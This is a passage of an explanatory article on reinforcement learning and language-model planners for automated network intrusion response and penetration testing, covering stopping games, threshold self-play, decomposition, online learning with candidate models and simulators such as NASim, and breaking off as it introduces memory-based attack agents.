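# Reinforcement learning for real-time network attack and defence, and its limits in security games with hidden information

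## What is reinforcement learning for network attack and defence?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives while interacting with an environment. In network security, researchers use it to respond to intrusions and to probe networks for weaknesses on their owners' behalf. Responding to an intrusion means deciding, moment by moment, whether to leave a machine alone, cut it off or rebuild it. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis at KTH in Stockholm, traces the research on response to four papers published between 2000 and 2009. Programs that mastered hard games, such as AlphaGo in Go, drew many more researchers to this work from the late 2010s.

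Go is an easier setting for reinforcement learning than a network, though. Both Go players see the whole board, whereas a network's defender sees alerts and traffic counts, and an intruder sees mostly the machines already reached. The defender and the intruder may also change tactics in response to each other.

### Intrusion, detection and response

An intrusion usually happens in stages. In Hammar's outline, the attacker enters through the same public gateway as ordinary customers, gathers information about the systems behind it, and exploits a vulnerability to take over a machine. The attacker then spreads to other machines, which is called lateral movement, and may disrupt critical services.

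The defender rarely watches any of this directly. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, describes an intrusion detection system (IDS) as software that automatically monitors events on a computer or network and searches for signs of possible incidents. A network-based IDS examines traffic, while a host-based IDS examines a single machine's logs, running processes and file changes. Both produce log entries and alerts for a security administrator.

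An alert is often weak evidence of an attack. Radack gives the example of a user who triggers one by mistyping an address and trying to connect to the wrong system. On a test network, Hammar found many false alerts in normal operation, although the distribution of alert counts shifted clearly during intrusions. The number of alerts also rose and fell with the number of customers arriving, so a busy period can look like an attack.

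*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, separates detection, response and recovery. Detection ends with a judgement that something is probably wrong, response is what the defender then does about it, and recovery returns systems to normal operation. Response includes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, for instance by moving an infected machine to an isolated network. Recovery may mean restoring a machine from a clean backup. These measures can be drastic. Hammar notes that operators shut down infected systems to limit the WannaCry attack of 2017, and a system that is shut down cannot serve its users, including customers.

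RL is designed for problems like responding to an attack, where a defender has to pick actions whose effects show up later and change what happens next, whereas detection only requires labelling events. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) leaves pure intrusion detection out of its definition of the field because it involves no automated response.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Management approves the test during planning, before any testing begins. Testers often use the same tools and techniques as criminals, but differ in having permission. Nelson and colleagues use a legal definition under which an incident jeopardises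 a system "without lawful authority". NIST warns that even experienced testers can damage a live system. Researchers often call an automated attacker a red agent and an automated defender a blue agent.

### The learning loop

A blue agent might be in charge of one machine, or host. At each time step it can wait, isolate the host from the network, or restore it from a clean copy. The agent's choice is the *action*, and the true condition of the host, clean or compromised, is the *state*. After each action, the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and moves to its next state. A *policy*, also called a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward.

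The designer of the training environment chooses the rewards and penalties. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical scheme: −2 for a compromised host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. Isolating a host might carry a penalty of −0.5 for every step it stays offline. Restoring and isolating are penalised even when no attack is under way, because both take the machine away from its users. Without those penalties, the agent could get a perfect score by restoring every host at every step, which would make the network unusable.

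The agent's goal is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. This example uses γ = 0.9, applies the −2 at every step while the host is compromised, and assumes that restoration works at once and no new intrusion follows. If the host is compromised, never restoring it gives −1.9 per step, for a return of −19. Restoring it gives −1 now and +0.1 at every later step, for a return of −0.1. If the host is clean, never restoring it gives a return of +1, and restoring it still gives −0.1. A needless restoration therefore lowers the defender's return by 1.1, while never restoring a compromised host lowers it by 18.9.

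An RL agent does not get these sums in advance. It has to find them by trial and error. One classic method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent currently rates "wait while compromised" at −5. It waits, receives −1.9, and finds the host still compromised, where its best action, restoring, is rated −0.1. This step gives a new estimate of −1.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −1.99. With α = 0.1, the rating moves a tenth of the way there, from −5 to about −4.7. As the agent learns to restore promptly, the rating settles near −1.99. Restoring at once returns −0.1, so waiting one step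 lowers the return by 1.89.

A table of estimates becomes too large to manage when a network has many hosts, each with several possible conditions. Researchers then replace the table with a neural network, and often use *policy gradient* methods, which directly adjust the policy toward actions that earned more reward than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most used of these methods.

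An agent makes many mistakes while learning, and no organisation wants those on its working network. Training therefore usually happens in a *simulation*, a program that computes an abstract model of the network. An *emulation*, which runs real software on virtual machines or containers, is closer to a real network but much slower. Hammar's simulations run in milliseconds, whereas real system commands take too long for training in the emulation to be practical.

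### From a visible network to a hidden opponent

The host example is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the agent can see the state. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. The name refers to the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If a machine that has crashed twice is more likely to crash again, the state has to include the number of crashes. With the rewards above, the best policy in the MDP is to wait when the host is clean and restore it when it is compromised.

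If the agent cannot see the state, the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP adds a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s, a), the probability of seeing o when the state is s and the last action was a. Recent models of network defence are POMDPs. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), the defender gets delayed, partial signals from host alerts and network telemetry, and never sees the attacker's location. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), the defender of an industrial plant sees only counts of network packets.

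An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state given everything it has seen and done. Bayes' rule updates the belief. For a single host and an alert spike it reads:

P(intrusion | spike) = P(spike | intrusion) × P(intrusion) / P(spike)

For example, suppose an intrusion has a prior probability of 1%, and a spike in alerts occurs with probability 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.05 otherwise. Out of 10,000 moments, 100 involve an intrusion, and 60 of those produce a spike. The other 9,900 produce 495 spikes. So 60 of the 555 spikes are genuine, and one spike raises the belief that there is an intrusion from 1% to about 11%. Although a spike is twelve times as likely during an intrusion as at other times, about nine in ten spikes are false alarms because intrusions are rare.

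A second, independent spike starts from 11% instead of 1%:

(0.6 × 0.108) / (0.6 × 0.108 + 0.05 × 0.892) ≈ 0.59

The belief is now about 59%. Had the second reading been quiet, the belief would have dropped to about 5%.

That calculation depends heavily on the spikes being independent, meaning that once we know whether there is an intrusion, seeing one spike doesn't help us predict the next. Hammar's finding that alerts follow customer traffic is a reason to doubt this, since one busy hour can cause both spikes. A defender who treats them as separate evidence will then be too confident. Adding the traffic level to the model corrects this, but the defender then has more states to track.

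The example also holds the hidden state still. In a full POMDP the state may change between observations, so the update has an extra stage. The agent first works out where the old belief would lead after its latest action, then weights each possibility by how well it explains the new observation:

new belief in s′ ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum runs over all the old states s, and the symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Actions affect the update through P. If the defender restores the host after the first spike, and restoration always works, the belief in an intrusion falls to zero. It stays at zero after a second spike unless the model allows for a new break-in.

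Under the earlier rewards, if the defender could only restore now or never, restoring would be the better choice once its belief passed 5.5%, where the risk of losing 18.9 balances the risk of wasting 1.1. The real threshold is higher because the defender can also wait a step to see whether another alert arrives.

In a POMDP, the attacker's actions are part of the environment's behaviour. According to Hicks and colleagues, the environment usually includes the hosts, ordinary users and attacker, and the attacker follows a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy is a reasonable assumption for a scripted attack, but a doubtful one for a person who notices the defences and changes tactics.

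A *partially observable stochastic game* treats the attacker as a player. It extends the POMDP to two or more agents, each with its own actions, observations and rewards, and the next state depends on all their actions. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) call this model a partially observable Markov game in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. Hammar uses a one-sided version in which the attacker sees the true state and everything the defender sees, including the defender's last action. This assumption is pessimistic about the attacker, but it simplifies the problem because only the defender has to form a belief about the state. That belief now depends on the strategy the defender thinks the attacker is following.

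### What it means to play well

When the model includes an opponent, a policy's return depends on what the opponent does, so "the policy with the highest return" no longer has a fixed meaning. Game theory supplies replacement terms, which a toy game can illustrate. A defender can watch either a database server worth 3 or a web server worth 1. The attacker picks one to attack without knowing which one the defender has chosen, and succeeds only if the defender is not watching it. The table gives the attacker's gain.

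| | Attack the database | Attack the web server |
|---|---|---|
| **Watch the database** | 0 | 1 |
| **Watch the web server** | 3 | 0 |

The game is *zero-sum* if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so a stolen database might be worth +3 to the attacker and −3 to the defender. Real networks fit this only roughly. If a defender takes a healthy server offline by mistake, the business loses money but the attacker may gain nothing. Hammar's one-sided game is still zero-sum, because this makes the mathematics much easier and gives the defender a worst-case guarantee.

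A *best response* is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent strategy. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to decide where to look. The attacker then gains 1.5 on average by attacking the database and 0.5 by attacking the web server, so the attacker's best response is to attack the database every time.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here the defender watches the database three times in four, and the attacker targets it one time in four. The attacker gains 0.75 on average whichever target it attacks, and the defender loses 0.75 on average whichever one it watches, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The attacker mostly targets the less valuable server because the database is guarded more often. Both players have to randomise because an opponent could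 exploit a predictable choice.

*Exploitability* measures how much more a worst-case opponent can gain against a strategy than against the equilibrium strategy, which therefore has an exploitability of zero. The coin-tossing defender can lose 1.5, compared with 0.75 at equilibrium, so the exploitability is 0.75. A defender who always watches the database can lose 1, so the exploitability is 0.25.

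Ranking defenders by an ordinary test score can give a very different result from ranking them by exploitability. Against a scripted attacker who always goes for the database, the defender who always watches the database loses nothing, while the equilibrium defender loses 0.75 on average, so the test ranks the exploitable strategy first.

The last term, *information set*, means all the game situations that a player cannot distinguish when it must act. Suppose the attacker in the toy game moves first, in secret. The defender then faces two possible situations, one for each target, and must choose its action with the same probabilities in both because they look identical. In poker, a player's information set contains every hand the opponents might hold, given the player's own cards and the betting so far. Poker and the toy game are both *imperfect-information games*, in which a player may lack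 information about the current situation. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the situations inside one information set. If a perfectly reliable alarm revealed the attacker's target, it would split the defender's information set in two. The defender could then watch the right server every time, and the attacker's average gain would fall from 0.75 to zero.

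## How does an agent learn when to respond to an intrusion?

Waiting too long to respond to an intrusion gives the attacker time to spread, but responding too early disrupts customers unnecessarily. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, treat this as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which someone watches a random process and chooses the best moment to act, like a house seller deciding which offer to accept. Their defender has a fixed list of measures and must take them in order, from the least to the most disruptive, so it only has to learn when to take the next one.

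### The stopping game

The game has three states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, and game over. At each time step, the attacker and the defender simultaneously choose "stop" or "continue". Here, "stop" means doing something and "continue" means waiting. The attacker can stop twice, first to start the intrusion and then to abandon it. The defender can stop a set number of times, and each stop is one defensive measure.

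The game ends if the attacker abandons the intrusion or the defender uses its last measure, which blocks all outside traffic. It can also end earlier, because at each step of an intrusion the measures already taken may stop the intrusion, with a probability that rises with each measure.

At each time step, the defender sees only the number of intrusion alerts, weighted by priority, and uses it to update its belief that an intrusion is under way. The game is one-sided in that the attacker sees everything, so it can also work out the defender's belief.

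The table gives the defender's reward at each step, where l is the number of measures the defender has left. The attacker receives the negative of this reward.

| | Defender stops | Defender continues |
|---|---|---|
| **No intrusion** | C / l (a cost) | 0 |
| **Intrusion under way** | R / l (a gain) | I (a cost) |

If the attacker abandons the intrusion, the reward for that step is zero. Dividing by l gives later measures more weight. The penalty for a needless stop is C/7 when seven measures are left and C when only one is left. This is appropriate because blocking every customer is much worse than resetting a few accounts.

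The attacker is "dynamic" only in its timing. It learns when to start and when to leave, but during the intrusion it runs commands drawn at random from a fixed list. The game doesn't model a human intruder's ability to change methods or targets, or to deliberately work more quietly.

### Why the best response is a set of thresholds

Against any fixed attacker strategy, one best response for the defender is to take the next measure when its belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold, and otherwise wait. The threshold depends on how many measures are left and never falls as the defender uses them up, so the defender needs at least as much certainty to block the gateway as to take its first, less drastic measure.

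A made-up example shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose the defender has one measure left, with R = 10, C = −5 and I = −2, and believes there is an intrusion with probability b. Stopping earns 10b − 5(1 − b) = 15b − 5 on average, and waiting earns −2b in the current step. Stopping is better by 17b − 5, which is positive once b passes about 29%. The full calculation also counts later steps, which moves the threshold. Hammar and Stadler prove that there is still only one, so the defender never has a reason to act at 40%, wait at 60% and act again at 80%.

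The proof needs an assumption about the alerts, called total positivity of order 2 (TP-2). It means that a higher alert count is never weaker evidence of an intrusion than a lower one. Formally, for any two counts x < y:

P(y | intrusion) / P(y | no intrusion) ≥ P(x | intrusion) / P(x | no intrusion)

The theorem requires, for example, that if 500 alerts are three times as likely during an intrusion as at other times, then 600 alerts are at least three times as likely. Hammar and Stadler checked this condition on their own alert data. Almost all of the roughly 72 million comparisons satisfied it, so the theorem applies approximately to their network.

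The attacker's best response also uses thresholds, provided that the defender never becomes less likely to act as its belief in an intrusion rises and always acts when certain of one. These thresholds apply to the probability that the defender is about to act. An attacker outside the network waits while that probability is high, and an attacker inside leaves when it gets too high.

These results make learning much easier. A general policy could assign any probability of acting to each combination of belief and number of remaining measures. With seven measures, the defender now has only seven numbers to learn and the attacker has 14.

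### Learning the thresholds

*Threshold Fictitious Self-Play* (T-FP) is the algorithm that learns these numbers. It belongs to a family of methods called fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. One round of T-FP works as follows:

1. The defender searches for the thresholds that do best against the attacker's current strategy.
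2. The attacker does the same against the defender's current strategy.
3. Each player adds its new thresholds to a list, and its next strategy is an even mixture of everything on that list.

The search in the first two steps works by trial and error. The defender nudges each of its seven thresholds up or down with equal probability. It plays one simulated game with the nudged thresholds and another with every nudge reversed, then moves its thresholds toward whichever version earned more reward. Each adjustment takes two simulated games, however many thresholds there are. The nudges and adjustments shrink over time, so the thresholds settle.

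A sharp threshold would hinder this search because a small nudge would often change nothing. T-FP therefore makes the probability of acting rise along a steep curve. With the threshold at 50%, the defender acts with probability 2% at a belief of 45%, 50% at a belief of 50%, and 98% at a belief of 55%.

The mixture in the third step matters because an attacker can exploit a predictable defender, as in the toy game with two servers. If half of the defender's past thresholds were 30% and half were 60%, it would act about half the time when its belief was 45%. The attacker can work out the belief but still cannot be sure whether the defender will act.

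Training ends when the strategies' exploitability is low enough. Hammar and Stadler estimate exploitability by adding up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. They find these best responses by search, so the estimate could be too low if the search missed a better response.

### From emulation to simulation and back

T-FP runs its games in a simulation, which is fast but cannot supply realistic alert statistics by itself. Hammar and Stadler therefore collect data from an emulation, use it to build the simulation, and then test the trained agent in the emulation.

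The emulation copies an organisation's network of 31 devices, including web servers, databases and a gateway. It runs Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system, which produces the alerts. Simulated customers arrive at an average rate of 20 per time step, and each time step lasts 30 seconds. The defender has seven measures:

| Order | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke user certificates and recover accounts that may be compromised |
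| 2 | Block the internet addresses that Snort has flagged |
| 3–6 | Drop traffic that triggers alerts, adding one priority level at a time |
| 7 | Block all traffic through the gateway |

The researchers recorded alerts over 23,000 time steps, or about eight days, and fitted one probability distribution to the alert counts from steps with an intrusion and another to the counts from steps without. Most counts are below 1,000 in both distributions, but very high counts are much more common during intrusions. A very high count is therefore strong evidence of an intrusion, while the defender can infer little from a low one.

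The simulation draws each alert count from one of these two distributions and has no other model of the network. Each count depends only on whether there is an intrusion, so the simulation has no busy hours that could produce several misleading spikes in a row. The emulation also has few busy hours, because customers arrive at a constant average rate.

### How the learned defender performed

Hammar and Stadler trained the agents four times with different random seeds. Each run had 500 rounds and took about five hours. After each round, they tested the current strategies in 500 simulated games and five emulated ones.

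The learned defender was compared with three fixed rules. The first takes a defensive measure whenever there is any alert. The second acts once Snort has dropped 100 packets. The third serves as a reference point because it is given the intrusion's start time, which the learned defender doesn't have, and takes all seven measures in the next seven steps.

The estimated exploitability fell to a low level within about 100 rounds in both the simulation and the emulation. The learned defender's reward rose during training, while the rewards of the any-alert rule and the Snort rule fell as the attacker improved. That attacker was training against the learned defender, so one trained to beat the Snort rule might have lowered that rule's reward further.

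An intrusion lasted two time steps on average against the learned defender and three against the Snort rule, a difference of about 30 seconds. Intrusions lasted almost no time against the any-alert rule, but only because it tended to use up all its measures before any intrusion began. The learned defender blocked the most attacker traffic of the strategies tested. It also blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule, while the any-alert rule blocked the most. The paper inconsistently describes the any-alert rule as blocking the least attacker traffic and also nearly all traffic.

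These results favour the learned defender, but mostly over simple rules. The paper does not compare it with a skilled operator using the same seven measures, which would have been a harder test. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not try the strategies on a working network. They argue that similar results in the simulation and the emulation are grounds for confidence. But the simulation used statistics from the emulation, so this agreement shows that the simple model captures the emulated network. It is weaker evidence about a network with different customers and attackers.

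T-FP also reached low exploitability much faster than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a general method that uses neural networks and makes no use of thresholds. This supports the paper's main idea that proving something about the solution in advance can greatly reduce the learning needed.

In the solved game, the defender was most vulnerable when it put the chance of an intrusion at about 25%, where its expected reward was lowest. At that level, the attacker benefits from the defender's doubt and still has time to do damage. The defender is least certain at 50%, but by then it is already likely to act.

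### Handling larger networks

The stopping game has a single state for the whole network, so the defender cannot isolate one server and leave another alone. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) gives each machine, or node, its own state. This state includes which network zone the node is in, whether the attacker has discovered it, and whether the attacker has compromised it. The defender can move a node to another zone, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down, or revoke access to it.

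With six zones, each node has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible conditions, so a network of 64 nodes has 24⁶⁴, or about 10⁸⁸, possible states. To handle this many states, Hammar and Stadler split the game into small pieces in three stages.

One method first separates the network into *workflows*, groups of nodes that together provide a service such as a website or email. If two workflows do not affect each other, the defender can solve them as separate games.

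They then split each workflow into single nodes. This is harder because shutting down one node can make the whole service less useful. They add that wider loss to the node's own costs, so that the best action in the node's small game is also the best action for that node in the full game.

Finally, they separate which measure to use on a node from when to use it. In their model every measure removes the attacker from the node completely, so the choice between measures depends only on their costs and on where the node is. Choosing when to act is again a stopping problem. The defender's belief now covers three possibilities (undiscovered, discovered and compromised), so a curve replaces the single threshold as the boundary between acting and waiting. The algorithm approximates this curve with a straight line, which takes two numbers to describe.

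The resulting algorithm, Decompositional Fictitious Self-Play, can learn best responses for all the nodes in parallel. Hammar and Stadler tested it on an emulated network with 64 nodes and ten workflows, using alert data from 10,000 time steps. Against fixed opponents, fully splitting the game earned almost as much reward as a reference strategy that knew the opponent's actions. Solving the whole game at once, or splitting it only into workflows, did not get close in the time they measured. In self-play, the algorithm converged significantly faster than NFSP.

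The split relies on the strong assumption that alerts and the attacker's progress at a node depend only on that node's condition. In the model, taking over one server therefore doesn't make the next one easier to attack, whereas in real lateral movement it can. The theory also places each node in exactly one workflow, but several workflows in the test network share switches. The method can handle a larger network partly because its model leaves out some of the connections that make large networks hard to defend.

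### When the defender's model is wrong

Both of these methods learn in advance from a model that the researchers assume to be correct and unchanging. But real networks get new software and customers, and defenders can misjudge the attacker. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NotPetya, a 2017 attack with malware built to destroy data. Researchers first mistook it for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to extortion, which delayed effective responses.

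In their method, Conjectural Online Learning, the defender starts with a set of candidate models and a probability for each. The candidates might differ in how often attacks succeed or how far ahead the attacker plans. At each time step, the defender goes through the following cycle:

1. It uses the latest alerts to update the probability of each candidate with Bayes' rule.
2. It draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities, and treats it as true for now.
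3. It looks a few steps ahead in that model and picks the action with the lowest expected cost, assuming that it will follow a simple default strategy afterwards.

The third step is called *rollout*. It improves on the default strategy without solving the whole game, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps the defender looks ahead. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the chosen model predicts those steps correctly, rollout's error is at most 2γˡ/(1 − γ) times the error of the default strategy, where γ is the discount factor and l is the number of lookahead steps. With γ = 0.9 and one step, the factor is 18, so the guarantee is very weak. The factor drops below 1 only at 29 steps, which would take a very long time to compute. In practice, the support for short lookahead therefore comes from the experiments.

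A second theorem covers the case where none of the candidates is true. If the network stops changing, the probabilities concentrate on the candidates whose predictions are closest to what the defender observes. If the strategies also converge, they reach a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as it can given its best available model. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because the best available model may still be poor.

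The researchers tested the method in four simulated scenarios and one emulated scenario. Given two candidates for each, the defender took five time steps to correctly identify how far ahead the attacker plans and 18 to identify the number of customers. When the number of customers changed at every step, the probabilities never settled.

The table compares the time each method needed to converge.

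| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Conjectural Online Learning, 2 candidates for the attacker's planning | 6.7 |
| Conjectural Online Learning, 8 candidates for the attacker's planning | 137.3 |
| Conjectural Online Learning, 4 candidates for the attacker's planning and 192 for the network | 194.6 |
| PPO against a fixed attacker | 9.2 |
| NFSP | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | about 4,800 |
| Each player repeatedly switching to a best response | did not converge |

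Hammar and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the methods aim at different kinds of solution. NFSP and fictitious play look for a Nash equilibrium in a correct model, which is harder to find. The last row still shows that when each player simply kept learning a best response to the other, their strategies cycled.

The emulated scenario compared the learning defender with two versions of Snort, one that blocked traffic triggering high-priority alerts and one that did the same for medium-priority alerts. Halfway through, the share of customers setting off high-priority alerts rose from 5% to 30%, and the attacker's share rose from 30% to 80%. The learning defender was among the best at both letting customers through and blocking the attacker, while each version of Snort did well at only one of these.

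This test was easier than the paper's title might suggest. The defender's two candidate models exactly matched the two alert patterns that occurred, so it had to notice a change but never had to cope with a wrong model. The attacker also followed a fixed strategy. Scenarios in which every candidate model was wrong were tested only in simulation.

Hammar's doctoral thesis combines these three papers with three others, which cover a simpler stopping problem with a fixed attacker, replicated services that keep running while some copies are compromised, and a planning method for CAGE-2, a public simulation of network defence. CSLE, an open-source platform, runs the emulations and simulations for all of this work. The thesis presents the result as the first demonstration of optimal response to intrusions on an IT infrastructure, though the response is optimal in the mathematical model and the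 infrastructure is emulated.

### Language models as planners

In all of this work, researchers must list the defender's possible actions beforehand and build a simulator to train the defender. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, use a language model to avoid both requirements. The model reads system logs and writes its own response actions in plain text, such as disconnecting a particular server and copying its disk as evidence.

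One incident-response system uses a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware, that was trained further on 68,000 examples of incidents with suitable responses. The system also looks up current information on the threats named in the logs. It then proposes three possible actions, uses the same language model to simulate the rest of the recovery three times for each, and picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. This is a form of rollout in which a language model replaces the simulator.

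Recovery has six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, fixing the weakness and restoring services. The researchers measured recovery time as the number of actions taken to complete all six, counting each unnecessary action twice. They used logs from 25 incidents in four published datasets, along with five false alarms.

| Method | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
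|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.46 | 3.00% |
| Full method without looking up threats | 14.68 | 4.13% |
| Full method without planning | 20.87 | 7.75% |
| Full method without the extra training | 25.68 | 12.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% |

The small model recovered fastest on average, taking 17% less time than Gemini 2.5 and 22% less than o3. Its advantage varied across the four datasets, and o3 did just as well on one of them. The large models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The results from incomplete versions of the agent will probably stay useful for longer. They show that planning and extra training each made a large difference, while looking up threats helped only a little.

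Hammar and colleagues also compared their system with PPO on two simulated incidents. Recovery times and failure rates were similar, but PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, while the language model needed none. Once trained, PPO chooses actions faster because it does not have to simulate possible futures before each one.

Language models can also propose actions that sound sensible but achieve nothing. The researchers prove that the chance of choosing such an action falls exponentially with the number of candidates considered, if the model's predictions are accurate enough. In their tests, the rate of useless actions fell roughly linearly rather than exponentially, which they take as a sign that the proof's conditions did not fully hold. In most cases, they recommend that a person check the proposed actions before carrying them out.

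*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) extends this approach, using one small language model to read logs, reason, plan and act. It reports recovery times 23% shorter than those of its baselines. The method's main limitation is that simulating outcomes with a language model can be slow on a complex network.

In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) divide the response to an intrusion between two programs. A conventional planner uses rollout on an abstract model of the network to decide which server to recover first. It might choose one that connects two compromised parts of the network, since recovering it makes the intrusion less likely to spread further. A language model then writes the commands for that server, and the system tries them on an emulated copy before using them.

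Across three attack scenarios on a five-server network, this approach reduced recovery time by 15.1% on average and raised the recovery rate by 33.6%, compared with leading language models. The planner estimates the condition of each server independently of the others. This simplifies the estimate but fits poorly with attacks that spread from one server to the next.

*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) also uses the emulated copy to check a language model's inference about the course of the attack. The system replays the inferred attack in the copy and corrects the inference before planning a recovery.

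The language-model planners can handle a much wider range of actions than the seven in the stopping game, but unlike T-FP, they do not train against an attacker who learns from the defender's responses. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu test on records of past incidents, where nothing the defender does can change the attacker's behaviour. Gao and colleagues let the attack spread during recovery, but according to fixed probabilities.

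## How have learning agents been used to probe networks for weaknesses?

The intruder in Hammar's models sees everything. A real penetration tester starts out knowing far less, and much of the job is finding out which machines exist and what software they run. Researchers who automate this job have to decide how much of the network to show the agent, because an agent that can see everything has no reason to learn to explore.

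### Penetration testing as a decision problem

Human testers start with different amounts of knowledge about the system. According to *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025), they have complete information in a white-box test, none in a black-box test, and some in a grey-box test, which imitates an insider attack.

CAGE-2, a public simulation of network defence, includes two attackers that follow fixed rules and don't learn. One knows the network's structure in advance, and the other has to search each subnet, or group of connected machines, for a way into the next. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* that the informed attacker moved from the user subnet to the enterprise subnet sooner.

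Learning agents usually train in simulators such as NASim (Network Attack Simulator), which Jonathon Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati released in 2019. It models a network as hosts in subnets, with firewalls that limit the traffic between them. In the version that Simon and colleagues use, the agent starts on one host at the edge of the network and has to gain full control of two hosts marked as sensitive. It can take four broad classes of action:

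| Class of action | What it requires | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Full control of a host | Reveals further hosts |
| Scan | A reachable host, and user-level access to see its processes | Reveals the operating system, services or processes |
| Gain access | A reachable host with the right operating system and service | Gives user-level access |
| Raise privileges | User-level access and the right operating system and process | Gives full control |

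These requirements force the agent to plan ahead. It may have to take over a host of little value because it can discover the next part of the network only from there.

The reward is the value of what the agent achieves minus the cost of the action. A scan costs 1, and an attempt to gain access or raise privileges costs 3. Full control of an ordinary host earns 5, and full control of a sensitive one earns 100. The higher cost of an attempt partly represents the risk of detection or disruption. The model has no defender, so it represents detection only through this cost.

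A rough calculation shows what these numbers encourage. In the experiments by Simon and colleagues, there are two possible operating systems, two services and two processes, and a host runs one of each. An attempt to gain access works against one combination of operating system and service, so one attempt in four fits a given host. The same goes for raising privileges. An agent that scans first can take over a reachable host in five actions, made up of three scans and two attempts, at a cost of 9. An agent that works blindly through both sets of four needs 2.5 attempts on average for each. That is also five actions, but they cost 15. (Both figures ignore the 10% of well-chosen attempts that fail at random.)

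Scanning therefore saves only 6 points on a host that may be worth 100, and it saves no time. Guessing becomes much less attractive when there are more possible services. With ten instead of two, an agent that didn't scan would need 10.5 attempts on average just to gain access.

### From planning to simulation

In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012), Carlos Sarraute, Olivier Buffet and Jörg Hoffmann modelled penetration testing as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Earlier automated planners treated the network as known, which required extensive scanning beforehand. In a POMDP, scanning is one of the actions the agent can choose, and it is worth doing only if the result could change what the agent does next.

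A POMDP planner computes a policy from known probabilities, but this computation quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Eight hosts, each with one of the eight software combinations in the example above, have 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible configurations, even without accounting for how the hosts are connected. Sarraute and colleagues therefore planned attacks on individual machines and combined them into an attack on the whole network.

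An RL agent avoids this calculation by learning from many simulated attacks, so researchers needed simulators. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim followed NASim in 2021 and focuses on what happens after a break-in. Its agent moves between compromised machines and raises its privileges, but does not carry out initial reconnaissance. CybORG, the simulator used in CAGE-2, appeared the same year and supports both attacking and defending agents.

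These simulators can hide the network from the agent, but Simon and colleagues found that most later work treated the problem as a fully observable MDP, and they cite five such papers from 2021 to 2024. In that setting, a scan carries a penalty and reveals nothing new, so the best policy never scans. The agent only has to find the route with the lowest total penalty through a known network. This could help an owner who has an accurate inventory and wants to know which route an attacker might take, but it gives little evidence of how an agent would cope with an unfamiliar network.

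Some researchers did keep the computer network hidden from the agent, and most of them gave the agent a neural network with memory. Terranova and colleagues (2024) instead added to the agent's input a record of past events, such as which vulnerabilities it had already exploited. But these studies typically trained and tested on a fixed computer network, and did not check whether a complicated memory was better than a simple one.

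### Comparing kinds of memory

To make that comparison, Simon and colleagues built StochNASim, a version of NASim that generates a new network of five to eight hosts for every episode. The operating systems, services and processes change too, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one attack.

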